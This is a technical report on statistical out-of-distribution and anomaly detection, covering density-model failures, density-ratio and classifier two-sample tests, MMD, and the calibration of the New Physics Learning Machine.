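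Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that there is no special reason to define normal inputs as those in the typical set. For example, if a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, but it is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with all-heads would leave the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. Most people who saw 100 heads in a row would still suspect a different coin, but they would be judging a density ratio, because they would be comparing this coin with another they can imagine, such as one with two heads.

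### Errors in small regions

Zhang and colleagues think the models assign the wrong density to images of house numbers. They argue that even an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution would not contain a house number, so the true density of these images is zero and the models should assign them zero too.

A good model could make this error by misplacing a small share of its probability. Suppose the reference distribution gives equal probability to each of a million normal images and none to 10,000 foreign ones. A model takes 1% of the probability away from the normal images and spreads it evenly over the foreign ones. Each foreign image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, while each normal image has 0.99/1,000,000 = 0.00000099. The model assigns every foreign image a higher probability than any normal one, yet only one in a hundred of the images it generates is foreign.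 Its average log-likelihood on normal images is −13.83, only 0.01 below the best possible value of −13.82. If there were only 100 foreign images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the log-likelihood would fall by about 0.0001.

The error misplaces only a little probability because the set of foreign images is small, and Zhang and colleagues give a reason to think that the set of house numbers is small. There are far more ways to arrange pixels in a textured picture than in a smooth one, and house numbers and handwritten digits are mostly smooth. Maximum likelihood training also does little to prevent the error, since giving a normal image almost no probability lowers the likelihood sharply, while putting a little probability elsewhere hardly lowers it.

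On this account, typicality tests work because they compensate for a known error in the model. If the model wrongly gives images of house numbers a very high likelihood, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whatever the true distribution looks like. The test results therefore fit both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true density is zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that it is, because even slight random noise in the pixels would make the density positive everywhere. Another of Zhang and colleagues' arguments is weaker. They took a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, trained a second Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples, and used both to detect CelebA faces. The exact density had an AUROC of 0.96, and the poorer copy had 0.98. They find it implausible that a wrong model would beat a perfect one, so they reject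 the idea that normal and foreign images overlap. But this result is ordinary when two distributions overlap. For example, with the two normal curves earlier in this report, a monitor that scored inputs by x itself beat one that used the exact p.

### What a flow learns about pixels

Estimation error says that the model is wrong, but not why it is wrong in favour of house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason inside RealNVP, a flow built from "coupling layers". Each layer divides the values of an image into two parts, often in a checkerboard pattern. It leaves one part, a, unchanged and uses it to transform the other, b:

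b′ = (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The log-likelihood of the image is the log-density of the final latent numbers plus the sum of all the values of s. Training therefore favours large scales, but a large scale also pushes b′ away from zero, into regions where the latent density is low. With a large scale, b′ stays near zero only if t(a) nearly cancels b, which means the layer must predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. If its error for a pixel falls from about 10 grey levels to about 1, it can multiply the scale by ten, which adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the log-likelihood.

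In both photographs and images of house numbers, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A flow layer that fills in each hidden pixel from its neighbours will therefore work on almost any picture, and best on smooth ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on images of clothing could fill in handwritten digits accurately.

They then changed the pattern so that each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer did badly, as expected, but the later layers reproduced even the digits almost perfectly. The first layer had stored information about the top half of the image in the bottom half, and the second layer read it back.

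Their other experiments tested the explanation by removing these shortcuts. They inserted a narrow layer that could pass on only a few numbers into the network that computes s and t. With 50 or 10 numbers, the flow trained on clothing gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. The change helped less with the flow trained on faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

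Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on the features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on features of faces or of house numbers separated those images from the other collections with AUROCs close to 1. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.73, better than chance but below the 0.90 Lee and colleagues had reported for a plain softmax score on the same two collections. Each image still had 1,792 features, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so the improvement cannot come simply from escaping the high dimensions of the shell example.

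The flows were also capable of making the distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained them to raise the likelihood of one collection and lower that of another. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with a version of PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of normal images could stay high. Maximum likelihood alone does not favor that solution. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any model and any finite set of foreign images, another density exists with the same values on the training data and arbitrarily high values on the foreign images.

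The later experiments suggest that estimation error is the main cause, and that the architecture determines which unfamiliar inputs the model rates too likely as a result. The evidence for this mechanism comes from flows with coupling layers, and Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to other flows. None of these experiments used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so it is still unclear whether the same explanation applies to them.

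### Changing the coordinates

A perfect density model would remove the estimation error, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that it still could not define an anomaly, because density depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the density in the new coordinates is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching the space around a point lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

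Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides x between 0 and 1 metre, with density p(x) = 2x, so large cubes are more common. A second factory makes cubes with all side lengths equally common, so q(x) = 1. An inspector might record each cube's side, the area of one face (x²) or its volume (x³). For a small cube with a side of 0.2 metres and a large one with a side of 0.8, the densities are these:

| Measurement | p, small cube | p, large cube | q, small cube | q, large cube | q/p, small cube | q/p, large cube |
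|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Face area | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 | 8.33 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

A monitor that flags low p(x) scores the small cube as more anomalous if the inspector records side lengths, and the large cube as more anomalous if the inspector records volumes. If the inspector records face areas, both cubes get the same score. A typicality test does not help, because with face areas every cube has exactly the average log-density.

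Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for nearly any scoring of the inputs, some change of coordinates produces densities equal to those scores. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So converting the data to a familiar distribution, such as a standard normal, does not make the density of a single point trustworthy.

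They also constructed an example in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A density-based detector flags the grey pixels but not the white ones, although the white ones stand out to a viewer. The grey is ten times rarer than the white, so this is a weaker objection to using density than the fact that the white pixels have the same density as the black ones. Those densities match because the probability of black is spread over a region of colours a thousand times larger, and the size of that region depends on the colour scale.

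Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that a point where the true density is zero has zero density in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can make it look normal. This limits Le Lan and Dinh's argument to foreign inputs that the reference distribution could also produce. The reply is of little use to a monitor, however, because a fitted model spreads some density over every possible image. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get high density in pixel coordinates. It shows only that an explanation must refer to something besides the density.

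### Likelihood ratios against a background model

A score based on q/p does not depend on the coordinates, as the last two columns of the table of cubes show, but computing it requires a guess about q.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed such a score to recognise DNA from bacteria that were absent from a classifier's training data. The likelihoods from a network trained on DNA from known bacteria separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. Likelihood depended strongly on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C, which is a poor guide to the particular patterns that identify a bacterium.

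Their remedy was to train a second model, p₀, on corrupted copies of the training data. They replaced each letter at random with some fixed probability, usually between 10% and 20%, which destroys the specific patterns but keeps much of the general composition. With higher scores for more unusual inputs, their score is

log p₀(x) − log p(x)

Suppose the general composition of a normal sequence contributes −1,000 to its log-likelihood under both models, and its specific patterns contribute −200 under p and −250 under p₀. A foreign sequence has a more common composition, which contributes −700 under both models, but its patterns contribute −260 under p and −255 under p₀. Likelihood alone makes the foreign sequence look more normal, at −960 compared with −1,200. The composition cancels out in the ratio, and the scores are −50 for the normal sequence and 5 for the foreign one.

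Ren and colleagues report that the ratio also did significantly better than plain likelihood on images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the ratio works only if the two models capture the background equally well. The developer also has to choose how much to corrupt the data. Ren and colleagues used other OOD data to make this choice. For example, when they tested on recently discovered bacteria, they chose the amount using bacteria discovered earlier, between 2011 and 2016. They say that simulated foreign inputs can also be used.

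*Input complexity* replaces the second model with an ordinary image compressor. If the compressor needs L(x) bits for an image, the score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x). In the Glow results above, −log₂ p(x) averages 10,641 bits for CIFAR-10 images and 7,339 for house numbers. If a compressor needed 12,500 and 8,000 bits respectively, the scores would be −1,859 and −661, and the house number's higher score would correctly mark it as more unusual. Zhang and Wischik note that this score is also a density ratio, in which the second distribution gives lower probability to images with longer compressed files.

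Zhang and Wischik argue against treating the ratio as a patch for a broken method. If the foreign distribution is q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, implies that no other score detects more foreign inputs at the same false-positive rate. Flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to p and detections in proportion to q, so a monitor should first flag the regions where q/p is highest. In their example with the narrow normal curve, these are the values near 0, where the reference is densest. Using the ratio raises the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94.

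Flagging inputs with low p(x) is the same as flagging inputs with a low ratio p(x)/q(x), where q, the density of foreign inputs, is constant. It therefore assumes that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, but whether a distribution is even depends on the coordinates. For example, if the side lengths of cubes are evenly distributed, their volumes are not. A developer who uses plain density therefore makes an unstated assumption about foreign inputs when choosing coordinates.

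This is a good argument for the ratio if one knows q. Zhang and Wischik also describe many existing scores, including those based on a classifier's uncertainty, as ratios against a proxy for q. This does not show that the proxy is realistic, because one can write almost any score as a ratio by choosing a suitable q afterwards. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a proxy that works for many kinds of foreign input, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no score based on a single input can beat chance against every possible q. But a monitor that has collected a batch of inspected inputs has a sample from q, so it can learn the ratio from data.

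## How does a neural network compare two samples by learning a density ratio?

Suppose a monitor has N_R reference inputs from p and a batch of N_D inspected inputs from q. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) recommends estimating the ratio of the two densities directly, rather than fitting a density model to each sample and dividing one estimate by the other, because estimating a density is hard. A classifier trained only to tell the two samples apart doesn't have to model what they have in common, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

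### From a classifier to a density ratio

The developer labels every reference input 0 and every inspected input 1, then trains a network to predict the label. Its output c(x) estimates the probability that an input at x is an inspected one. A small region of volume v around x contains, on average, a = N_D q(x)v inspected inputs and b = N_R p(x)v reference inputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the region contributes

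−a log c − b log(1 − c)

This is lowest when a/c = b/(1 − c), which means c = a/(a + b). The best output is therefore the share of inputs in the region that are inspected ones:

c(x) = N_D q(x) / (N_D q(x) + N_R p(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) and rearranging gives the density ratio:

q(x)/p(x) = (N_R/N_D) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

Suppose there are 100,000 reference inputs and 10,000 inspected ones. If both come from the same distribution, one in eleven inputs in any region is an inspected one, so the classifier's output c is 0.091 and the density ratio is 1. Where c is 0.5, the two kinds are equally common even though the reference sample is ten times larger, so the ratio is 10. An output of 0.5 usually means that a classifier is unsure, but here it means that such inputs are heavily overrepresented in the inspected sample.

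The derivation assumes a network flexible enough to output the best c at every point, and enough data to find it. When c is close to 1, small errors matter a great deal. In the same example, c = 0.99 gives a ratio of 990, while c = 0.98 gives 490. Yamada and colleagues propose estimating a relative ratio instead:

q(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x))

The relative ratio can never exceed 1/α, even where p(x) is almost zero. If α is the inspected share of all the inputs, 1/11 here, the relative ratio is 11c(x), so the two outputs give 10.9 and 10.8. It is more stable, but it barely distinguishes a ratio of 990 from one of 490. This limitation matters most when p and q are far apart.

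### Classifier two-sample tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn such a classifier into a test of whether p = q. They mix two samples of equal size, train the classifier on some of the inputs, and measure its accuracy on the rest. A flexible network can memorise the labels of its training inputs, so high accuracy on those would not show that p and q differ.

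If p = q, no classifier can do better than chance on the held-out inputs, and the number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For n = 1,000, the accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-positive rate therefore raises an alarm when the accuracy exceeds 52.6%.

If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + δ, the power at that false-positive rate is approximately

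Φ( (δ√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − δ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A classifier with a true accuracy of 53% detects the difference 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs and 98% of the time with 4,000. But every input held out for testing is one fewer for training, and a less well-trained classifier has a smaller δ.

Training also adds randomness, through the choice of training data, the network's starting weights and the optimisation. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates this variation from the variation due to a finite test set, and therefore averages its results over several training runs.

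Accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting a small localised anomaly. In the earlier example, 5% of a batch falls between 0.49 and 0.51, where the ratio is about 8. If the held-out set has 500 inputs from each sample, that interval holds about 28 inspected inputs and only three or four reference ones. But the best possible classifier, which labels everything in the interval as inspected and everything else as reference, is only 52.5% accurate, so a test based on accuracy misses the anomaly more than half the time.

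A better statistic uses how far the classifier's output c is from one half, as well as which side it falls on. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) bases its test on the logit, log(c/(1 − c)), which equals the log density ratio plus a constant. One can average the logit over each held-out sample and take the difference between the two averages. If the network has learned the right ratio, the difference in this example is about nine times the standard deviation it would have if both samples came from p.

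Another adjustment is needed when the two samples differ in size, which is common in monitoring because the reference sample is usually much larger than the batch being inspected. With ten reference inputs for each inspected one, a classifier that always answers "reference" is 91% accurate without having learned to tell the samples apart. Averaging the error rates on the two samples brings chance level back to 50%. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) studies classifier tests for samples of unequal size.

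### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2h²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. The statistic is

MMD² = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the inspected sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

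Suppose the reference inputs are 0 and 1, the inspected inputs are 2 and 3, and h = 1. The two inputs within each sample have a similarity of 0.61, and the four pairs with one input from each sample have an average similarity of 0.22, so MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.77. With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

When only a fraction ε of the inputs is anomalous, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if all of them were. If 5% are anomalous, it is 1/400 of the full value. The test can still detect the anomalies if the samples are large enough, but this depends on the kernel width h. If the kernel is much wider than the anomaly, it averages the anomalous inputs with those around them. If it is very narrow, few inputs are close enough to compare.

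Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that kernel tests require the developer to choose a representation of the data in advance and give results in units that are hard to interpret. In their experiments, a small neural network always detected the difference between papers on two machine-learning topics, for all five pairs of topics. An MMD test that compares all pairs of inputs had a power between 0.88 and 1.00. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the two tests performed almost equally, with a power of 0.997 for the classifier and 1.00 for MMD. These were easy problems in which the whole sample changed, so the results are little evidence of how well either test detects small anomalies. MMD also has the advantage that every input can go into the test once h is fixed.

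### The New Physics Learning Machine

Particle physicists have developed the learned ratio into a test for small anomalies of unknown shape. At a collider such as the Large Hadron Collider, each input (an "event") is a list of measurements from one collision. The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicts the distribution of events, and physicists can simulate as large a reference sample as their computers allow. They don't know what a new particle would look like in the data, but they can add simulated signals of known size and measure how often a test finds them. This makes particle physics useful for testing OOD monitors, which usually have only a limited sample from p and no agreed description of what might go wrong.

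Earlier experiments have ruled out most large effects, so D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues expect a new effect to be either a sizable excess in a region with few events or a small change spread over many events (*Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, 2021).

The traditional search looks for one predicted signal, such as a narrow peak at a particular mass, and can miss a peak at a different mass. Comparing histograms requires fewer assumptions, but the unchanged bins add noise. With 1,000 such bins, the chi-squared statistic has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 45, while an excess of five standard deviations in one bin adds only about 25.

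D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018), in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, proposed using a neural network to describe the departure instead. Their method became known as the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM). Let n_0(x) be the density of events that the reference predicts, scaled so that it adds up to the expected number of events N_0 instead of to one. The alternative is

n(x) = n_0(x) e^{f(x)}

where f is the network's output. If f(x) = 0, events at x are as common as predicted, and if f(x) = log 2, they are twice as common. The exponential keeps n(x) positive.

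The number of events varies at random around its expected value, following a Poisson distribution. The log-likelihood of the data under the alternative, minus that under the reference, is then the sum of f(x) over the observed events minus the number of extra events that the alternative predicts. That number is an integral over n_0, which the method estimates from the reference sample by giving each of its N_R events a weight of N_0/N_R. Changing the sign gives the loss:

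L = (N_0/N_R) Σ_reference (e^{f(x)} − 1) − Σ_inspected f(x)

Suppose the reference predicts E events in a small region and the experiment observes O. If f is constant there, the region contributes E(e^f − 1) − Of to the loss. This is lowest when Ee^f = O, so the best value is f = log(O/E). With unlimited data, f(x) becomes the log of the ratio of the true event density to the reference event density. If the total number of events is as predicted, this is the log density ratio log(q(x)/p(x)).

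The test statistic is

t = −2L

with L taken at the end of training. It equals twice the log-likelihood gained by replacing the reference with the best alternative the network could find. In a region with 7 expected and 57 observed events, for example, f is 2.1 and the contribution to t is 139. A region with exactly the expected number contributes nothing.

The cross-entropy loss would give the same f, apart from a constant that depends on the sample sizes. D'Agnolo and Wulzer tried cross-entropy first, but the likelihood loss performed better in every example they studied.

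However, if an observed event has no reference event nearby, the network can lower the likelihood loss without limit by making f a tall, narrow spike at that point. D'Agnolo and Wulzer prevent this with weight clipping, which caps the size of the network's weights so that f can't change too sharply.

### Calibrating the statistic

Even without an anomaly, the network will fit random fluctuations and make t positive. An operator therefore needs to know how large t usually gets when p = q.

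When the classifier is scored on held-out inputs, permutation is the simplest way to test whether the result could be due to chance. If p = q, the labels "reference" and "inspected" carry no information, so shuffling them should not systematically change the result. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* shuffles the held-out labels a few hundred times and recomputes the statistic each time. The network does not need retraining because its outputs stay the same. *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis* (2024) also uses permutation to set the threshold for its statistic, the difference between the network's average outputs on the two samples.

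Another solution is to rank the inspected input's score among the scores of held-out reference inputs. If the input comes from p, every rank is equally likely. The rank gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed. If three of 99 reference inputs score at least as high as the inspected input, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) studies tests of this family and proves that they keep the false-positive rate at or below its stated value even if the classifier is weak, biased or overfitted. A worse classifier reduces the tests' power to detect a real change.

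NPLM cannot use the quick form of permutation because it computes t on the same data that trained the network. D'Agnolo and Wulzer instead simulated 1,000 anomaly-free data sets, trained a new network on each and recorded the values of t. The p-value is the share of these runs with a t at least as large as the observed one. If no run reaches the observed t, we can conclude only that the p-value is below about 0.1%. Physicists often convert a p-value into a number of standard deviations, Z, so that 5% corresponds to Z = 1.64 and 0.13% to Z = 3.

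#### Why the chi-squared law fails

Wilks' theorem, a classical result, can replace these simulations only under certain conditions. When they hold, twice the log-likelihood gain follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean equals the number of fitted parameters. D'Agnolo and Wulzer's one-dimensional network had 13 parameters, and on anomaly-free data its t closely followed a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 13. When they added a second variable that carried no information about the signal and used another network with 13 parameters, t was larger than the theorem predicts. The median result for the same simulated signal fell from 3.2 to 1.4 standard deviations.

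*Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (Lei, 2026) explains why the theorem's conditions fail for neural networks. The theorem requires that the data determine each parameter. When there is no anomaly, the best f is zero everywhere, which a network can produce by setting its last layer to zero. The weights in the earlier layers then have no effect and could take any value. The theorem also requires the true parameters to lie away from the edge of the allowed range, but weight clipping pushes some parameters onto that edge. Finally, the number of parameters must be small compared with the information in the data.

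D'Agnolo and colleagues knew that the chi-squared law might fail, so they set the clipping limit to make it hold. In 100 anomaly-free runs at each limit, the average t was 10.3 with a limit of 4, 13.0 with 9 and 15.6 with 35. They chose 9, and argued that a departure from the law is a sign of overfitting in regions with few events.

D'Agnolo and colleagues wanted t to follow a chi-squared distribution because this could reduce the number of simulations needed. Physicists never know the reference perfectly. For example, the detector may record every momentum too high by a small, unknown amount. Such unknown quantities, called nuisance parameters, change the predicted distribution, and each possible value would need its own set of simulations. If t follows the same chi-squared distribution for all of them, one set is enough. They checked that their t behaved this way.

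Lei objects that the clipping limit then determines both which anomalies the network can represent and whether the p-value is correct, so a physicist cannot adjust it to gain power without disturbing the calibration. In a five-dimensional benchmark, changing only the second digit of the limit noticeably changed the distribution of t.

### Cross-fitting and centring

Lei judges the fitted departure by how well it predicts events that the network has not seen, so that overfitting lowers the statistic instead of raising it. A single split into training and test data would waste events, though. Earlier work on NPLM found that a 50/50 split reduced power as much as throwing away half the data.

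Cross-fitting avoids most of this loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the inspected events, and the reference events if there is only a sample of them, into ten groups at random.
2. For each group k, use the other nine to estimate the nuisance parameters and train a network φ_k, which estimates the log ratio.
3. Add up φ_k over the inspected events in group k and subtract the total that the fitted reference predicts.
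4. Add the ten results to get S, divide by its estimated standard deviation to get Z, and raise an alarm if Z exceeds 1.64 (for a 5% false-positive rate).

Every event is used for both training and testing, but no network is tested on an event it was trained on. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) also considers the problem of using data twice, but in a different setting. It checks a classifier's predicted probabilities by training a second network to tell real labels from labels drawn at random with those probabilities.

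The subtraction in the third step is called centring. Without it, a held-out test that requires a gain in log-likelihood above zero starts with a deficit, because a network that has fitted noise predicts new data worse than the reference does. Suppose the reference correctly predicts 100 events in some region of a held-out group, but the network has fitted noise and outputs φ = 0.1 there, which amounts to predicting 110.5 events. The average gain is then 0.1 × 100 − 10.5, or about −0.5. The centred statistic is 0.1 × (O − 100), where O is the observed number of events, and it averages zero when nothing has changed.

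#### The variance of the statistic

The standard deviation of S has to account for random variation in the number and position of held-out events, uncertainty in the estimated nuisance parameters, and the finite size of the reference sample. With five simulated reference events for each expected inspected event, ignoring the reference sample's finite size would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 7%.

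Cross-fitting adds another kind of correlation, because each event helps to train nine of the ten networks. Lei starts from a theorem showing that these correlations are negligible if training is stable, meaning that replacing one event changes φ very little relative to φ's overall size. In Lei's experiments, this condition always failed on anomaly-free data. There was nothing real to learn, so φ consisted of noise, and its size was no larger than the variation from one fit to the next.

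Lei therefore adds a correction that estimates how sensitive each fit is to its training events. In a simple linear model, this sensitivity doubles the variance, so ignoring it would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 12%. In the five-dimensional experiments, the uncorrected rate was between 9% and 11%.

#### False-positive rates

With the correction, the rates came close to their targets. Lei ran 400 anomaly-free data sets for each setting, including settings where a nuisance parameter was one standard deviation from its expected value.

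| Benchmark | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, neural network | 3.3% to 7.0% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| One feature, fixed set of curves | 3.0% to 6.5% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| Five features, neural network | 3.5% to 5.8% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

With 400 runs, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so even the 7.0% rate is only about two standard errors above 5%. The calibration also held when the clipping limit and the length of training changed.

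The evidence for these rates is experimental, because no theorem yet covers the unstable case that Lei encountered. The experiments also cannot check very small false-positive rates. Physicists usually require Z = 5 before they claim a discovery, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in 3.5 million, and 400 runs are too few to show whether the normal approximation is accurate at p-values that small.

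#### Power compared with NPLM

The five-feature benchmark simulates collisions that produce two leptons (electrons or similar particles), with 8,700 expected events. One signal is a narrow resonance, a new particle that adds about 120 events around a single mass. The other is a broad deformation that changes the whole distribution slightly. In the one-feature benchmark, with 2,000 expected events, the broad signal is an excess of 180. Lei compares the new test with the figures that D'Agnolo and colleagues had published for NPLM:

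| Benchmark | Signal | Lei's network, median Z | NPLM, median Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | Narrow resonance | 2.80 | 3.9 |
| Five features | Broad deformation | 7.00 | 5.1 |
| One feature | Broad excess | 1.19 | 1.9 |

Each gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Lei suggests that a small network with a short training run and tightly clipped weights can easily fit a smooth change across five features, but has trouble with a narrow peak where events are sparse. The network still detected the resonance in 84% of data sets at a 5% false-positive rate.

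On the one-feature data, Lei's test did worse than NPLM on the broad excess and about as well on two narrow peaks, so it is not generally better at finding broad signals. On the smaller peak, which had only ten events, replacing the network with a fixed set of smooth curves and bumps raised the detection rate from 65% to 76%. Lei admits that this comparison may be too favourable, because the bumps were about as wide as the peak.

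Separating calibration from tuning makes it easier to improve power. With a looser clipping limit, the median Z for the five-feature deformation rose from 7.0 to between 8.7 and 9.5, while the false-positive rate stayed near 5%. But in one dimension, a tighter limit helped detect the broad excess, while a looser one helped detect a narrow peak. Someone who does not know the anomaly's shape therefore cannot tell which setting is best. Trying several settings until one raises an alarm would increase the false-positive rate unless the threshold were adjusted for the repeated tests.

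The new test also takes much less computation. Training one NPLM network on the five-feature data takes a few hours of processor time, and calibrating by simulation would require hundreds of such runs. Lei trained the ten networks for one data set in about half a minute on a single graphics processor.

### What the results mean for a batch and for one input

An alarm is evidence that q differs from p, not that any particular input is anomalous. The p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed. With enough data, even a tiny, harmless shift will set off an alarm. A monitor that tests one batch a minute at a 1% false-positive rate raises about 14 false alarms a day.

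A difference between the two samples might come from a fault in the reference sample rather than from the inspected inputs. If the reference sample contains the anomaly in the same proportion as the inspected inputs, the two distributions are the same and no two-sample test can detect the anomaly.

The learned ratio can help locate the difference. Suppose the inspected distribution is the mixture q = (1 − ε)p + εa, as before, and the ratio at x is r. Then the probability that an inspected input at x is anomalous is

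1 − (1 − ε)/r

In the example with 5% of inputs between 0.49 and 0.51, r is about 8 in that interval, so the probability is 88%. An operator rarely knows ε, but the probability is always at least 1 − 1/r, which is 87.5% here. A ratio of 1.1 guarantees a probability of only 9%. Even when the ratio is high, the operator cannot use it to pick out the seven or so normal inputs among the 57 in the interval, because they have the same values as the anomalies.

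These probabilities are only as accurate as the estimate of r. On anomaly-free data, D'Agnolo and Wulzer's networks sometimes departed considerably from the true distribution in regions with few events. The operator should first check whether the batch as a whole is abnormal, then look for the inputs with the highest ratios. Scoring each input with a network that was not trained on it, as in cross-fitting, also keeps a lone input in a sparse region from raising its own ratio.

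## How does a localised anomaly differ from a shift of the whole domain?

A failing sensor might produce 50 strange inputs in a batch of 1,000 and leave the other 950 unchanged, whereas a new camera changes all 1,000 slightly. The failing sensor produces the same mixture as before, q = (1 − ε)p + εs, where s (previously written a) is the distribution of the anomalies and is concentrated in one region. The density ratio q/p can be very large in that region and is 1 − ε everywhere else. In a global shift, the ratio differs slightly from 1 almost everywhere. For example, if the mean of a standard normal increases by 0.1, the ratio stays between 0.82 and 1.21 for 95% of reference inputs.

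### The strongest possible signal

Many batch tests give each input a score h(x) and average the scores over n inputs. If nothing has changed, the average varies around its expected value E_p[h] with a standard deviation of σ_p(h)/√n. The strength of a signal is the number of standard deviations by which the departure moves the average:

z = √n × (E_q[h] − E_p[h]) / σ_p(h)

Let r(x) be the density ratio q(x)/p(x). Averaging h over q is the same as averaging r × h over p, so the difference in brackets is E_p[(r − 1)h]. This is the covariance of h and r among reference inputs, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Therefore

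z = ρ √n σ_p(r)

The signal is strongest when ρ = 1, which happens when the score is the density ratio itself. The variance of the ratio among reference inputs is called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(r − 1)²]

In words, it takes the gap between the density ratio and 1 at each reference input, squares it and averages the squares. It is zero only if p and q are the same. The best possible signal is then

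z ≈ √(n χ²(q‖p))

*Statistical Distances and Their Role in Robustness* (Markatou, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proves this maximum for discrete distributions, and *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives the same formula for distributions in general.

For the mixture, q − p = ε(s − p), so χ²(q‖p) = ε²χ²(s‖p) and

z ≈ ε√(n χ²(s‖p))

Halving the anomaly fraction quadruples the number of inputs needed for the same signal. The other factor, χ²(s‖p), depends on how common normal inputs are in the anomalous region. If s has the same shape as p within a region that holds a share P of the reference probability, then χ²(s‖p) = 1/P − 1, which is 99 for a region that holds 1% and 999 for one that holds 0.1%. An anomaly of a given width is therefore harder to detect in the bulk of the reference distribution than in its tail.

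These formulas use the best score, q/p, which requires knowing the form of the departure. A monitor that has to learn or search for the departure gets a weaker signal. The formulas also treat the average as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the signal comes from a handful of inputs.

### Two examples with 1,000 inputs

Suppose the mean of a standard normal distribution shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. The χ² divergence is e^0.01 − 1, or about 0.01, so 1,000 inputs give z ≈ 3.2. Averaging the inputs gives almost the same z, because x has a correlation of 0.998 with the density ratio. With a 5% false-positive rate, testing this average detects the shift in 94% of such batches.

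A monitor that scores each input separately can barely detect this shift. A one-sided threshold at 1.645 flags 5% of normal inputs and 6.1% of shifted ones. Per 1,000 inputs, the operator gets 61 alarms instead of 50, with nothing to distinguish the extra 11 from the rest.

For a localised anomaly, take the earlier batch in which 5% of the inputs fall between 0.49 and 0.51. That interval holds 0.7% of the reference probability, so χ²(s‖p) is about 141 and z ≈ 0.05 × √(1,000 × 141) = 18.8. The table gives the signal for several scores, with a minus sign where the average falls:

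| Score, averaged over the batch | Global shift of 0.1 | 5% of inputs near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio (best possible) | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| x | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| x², which ranks inputs by how low their density is | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 if x is above 1.645, otherwise 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 if x is between 0.49 and 0.51, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 18.8 |

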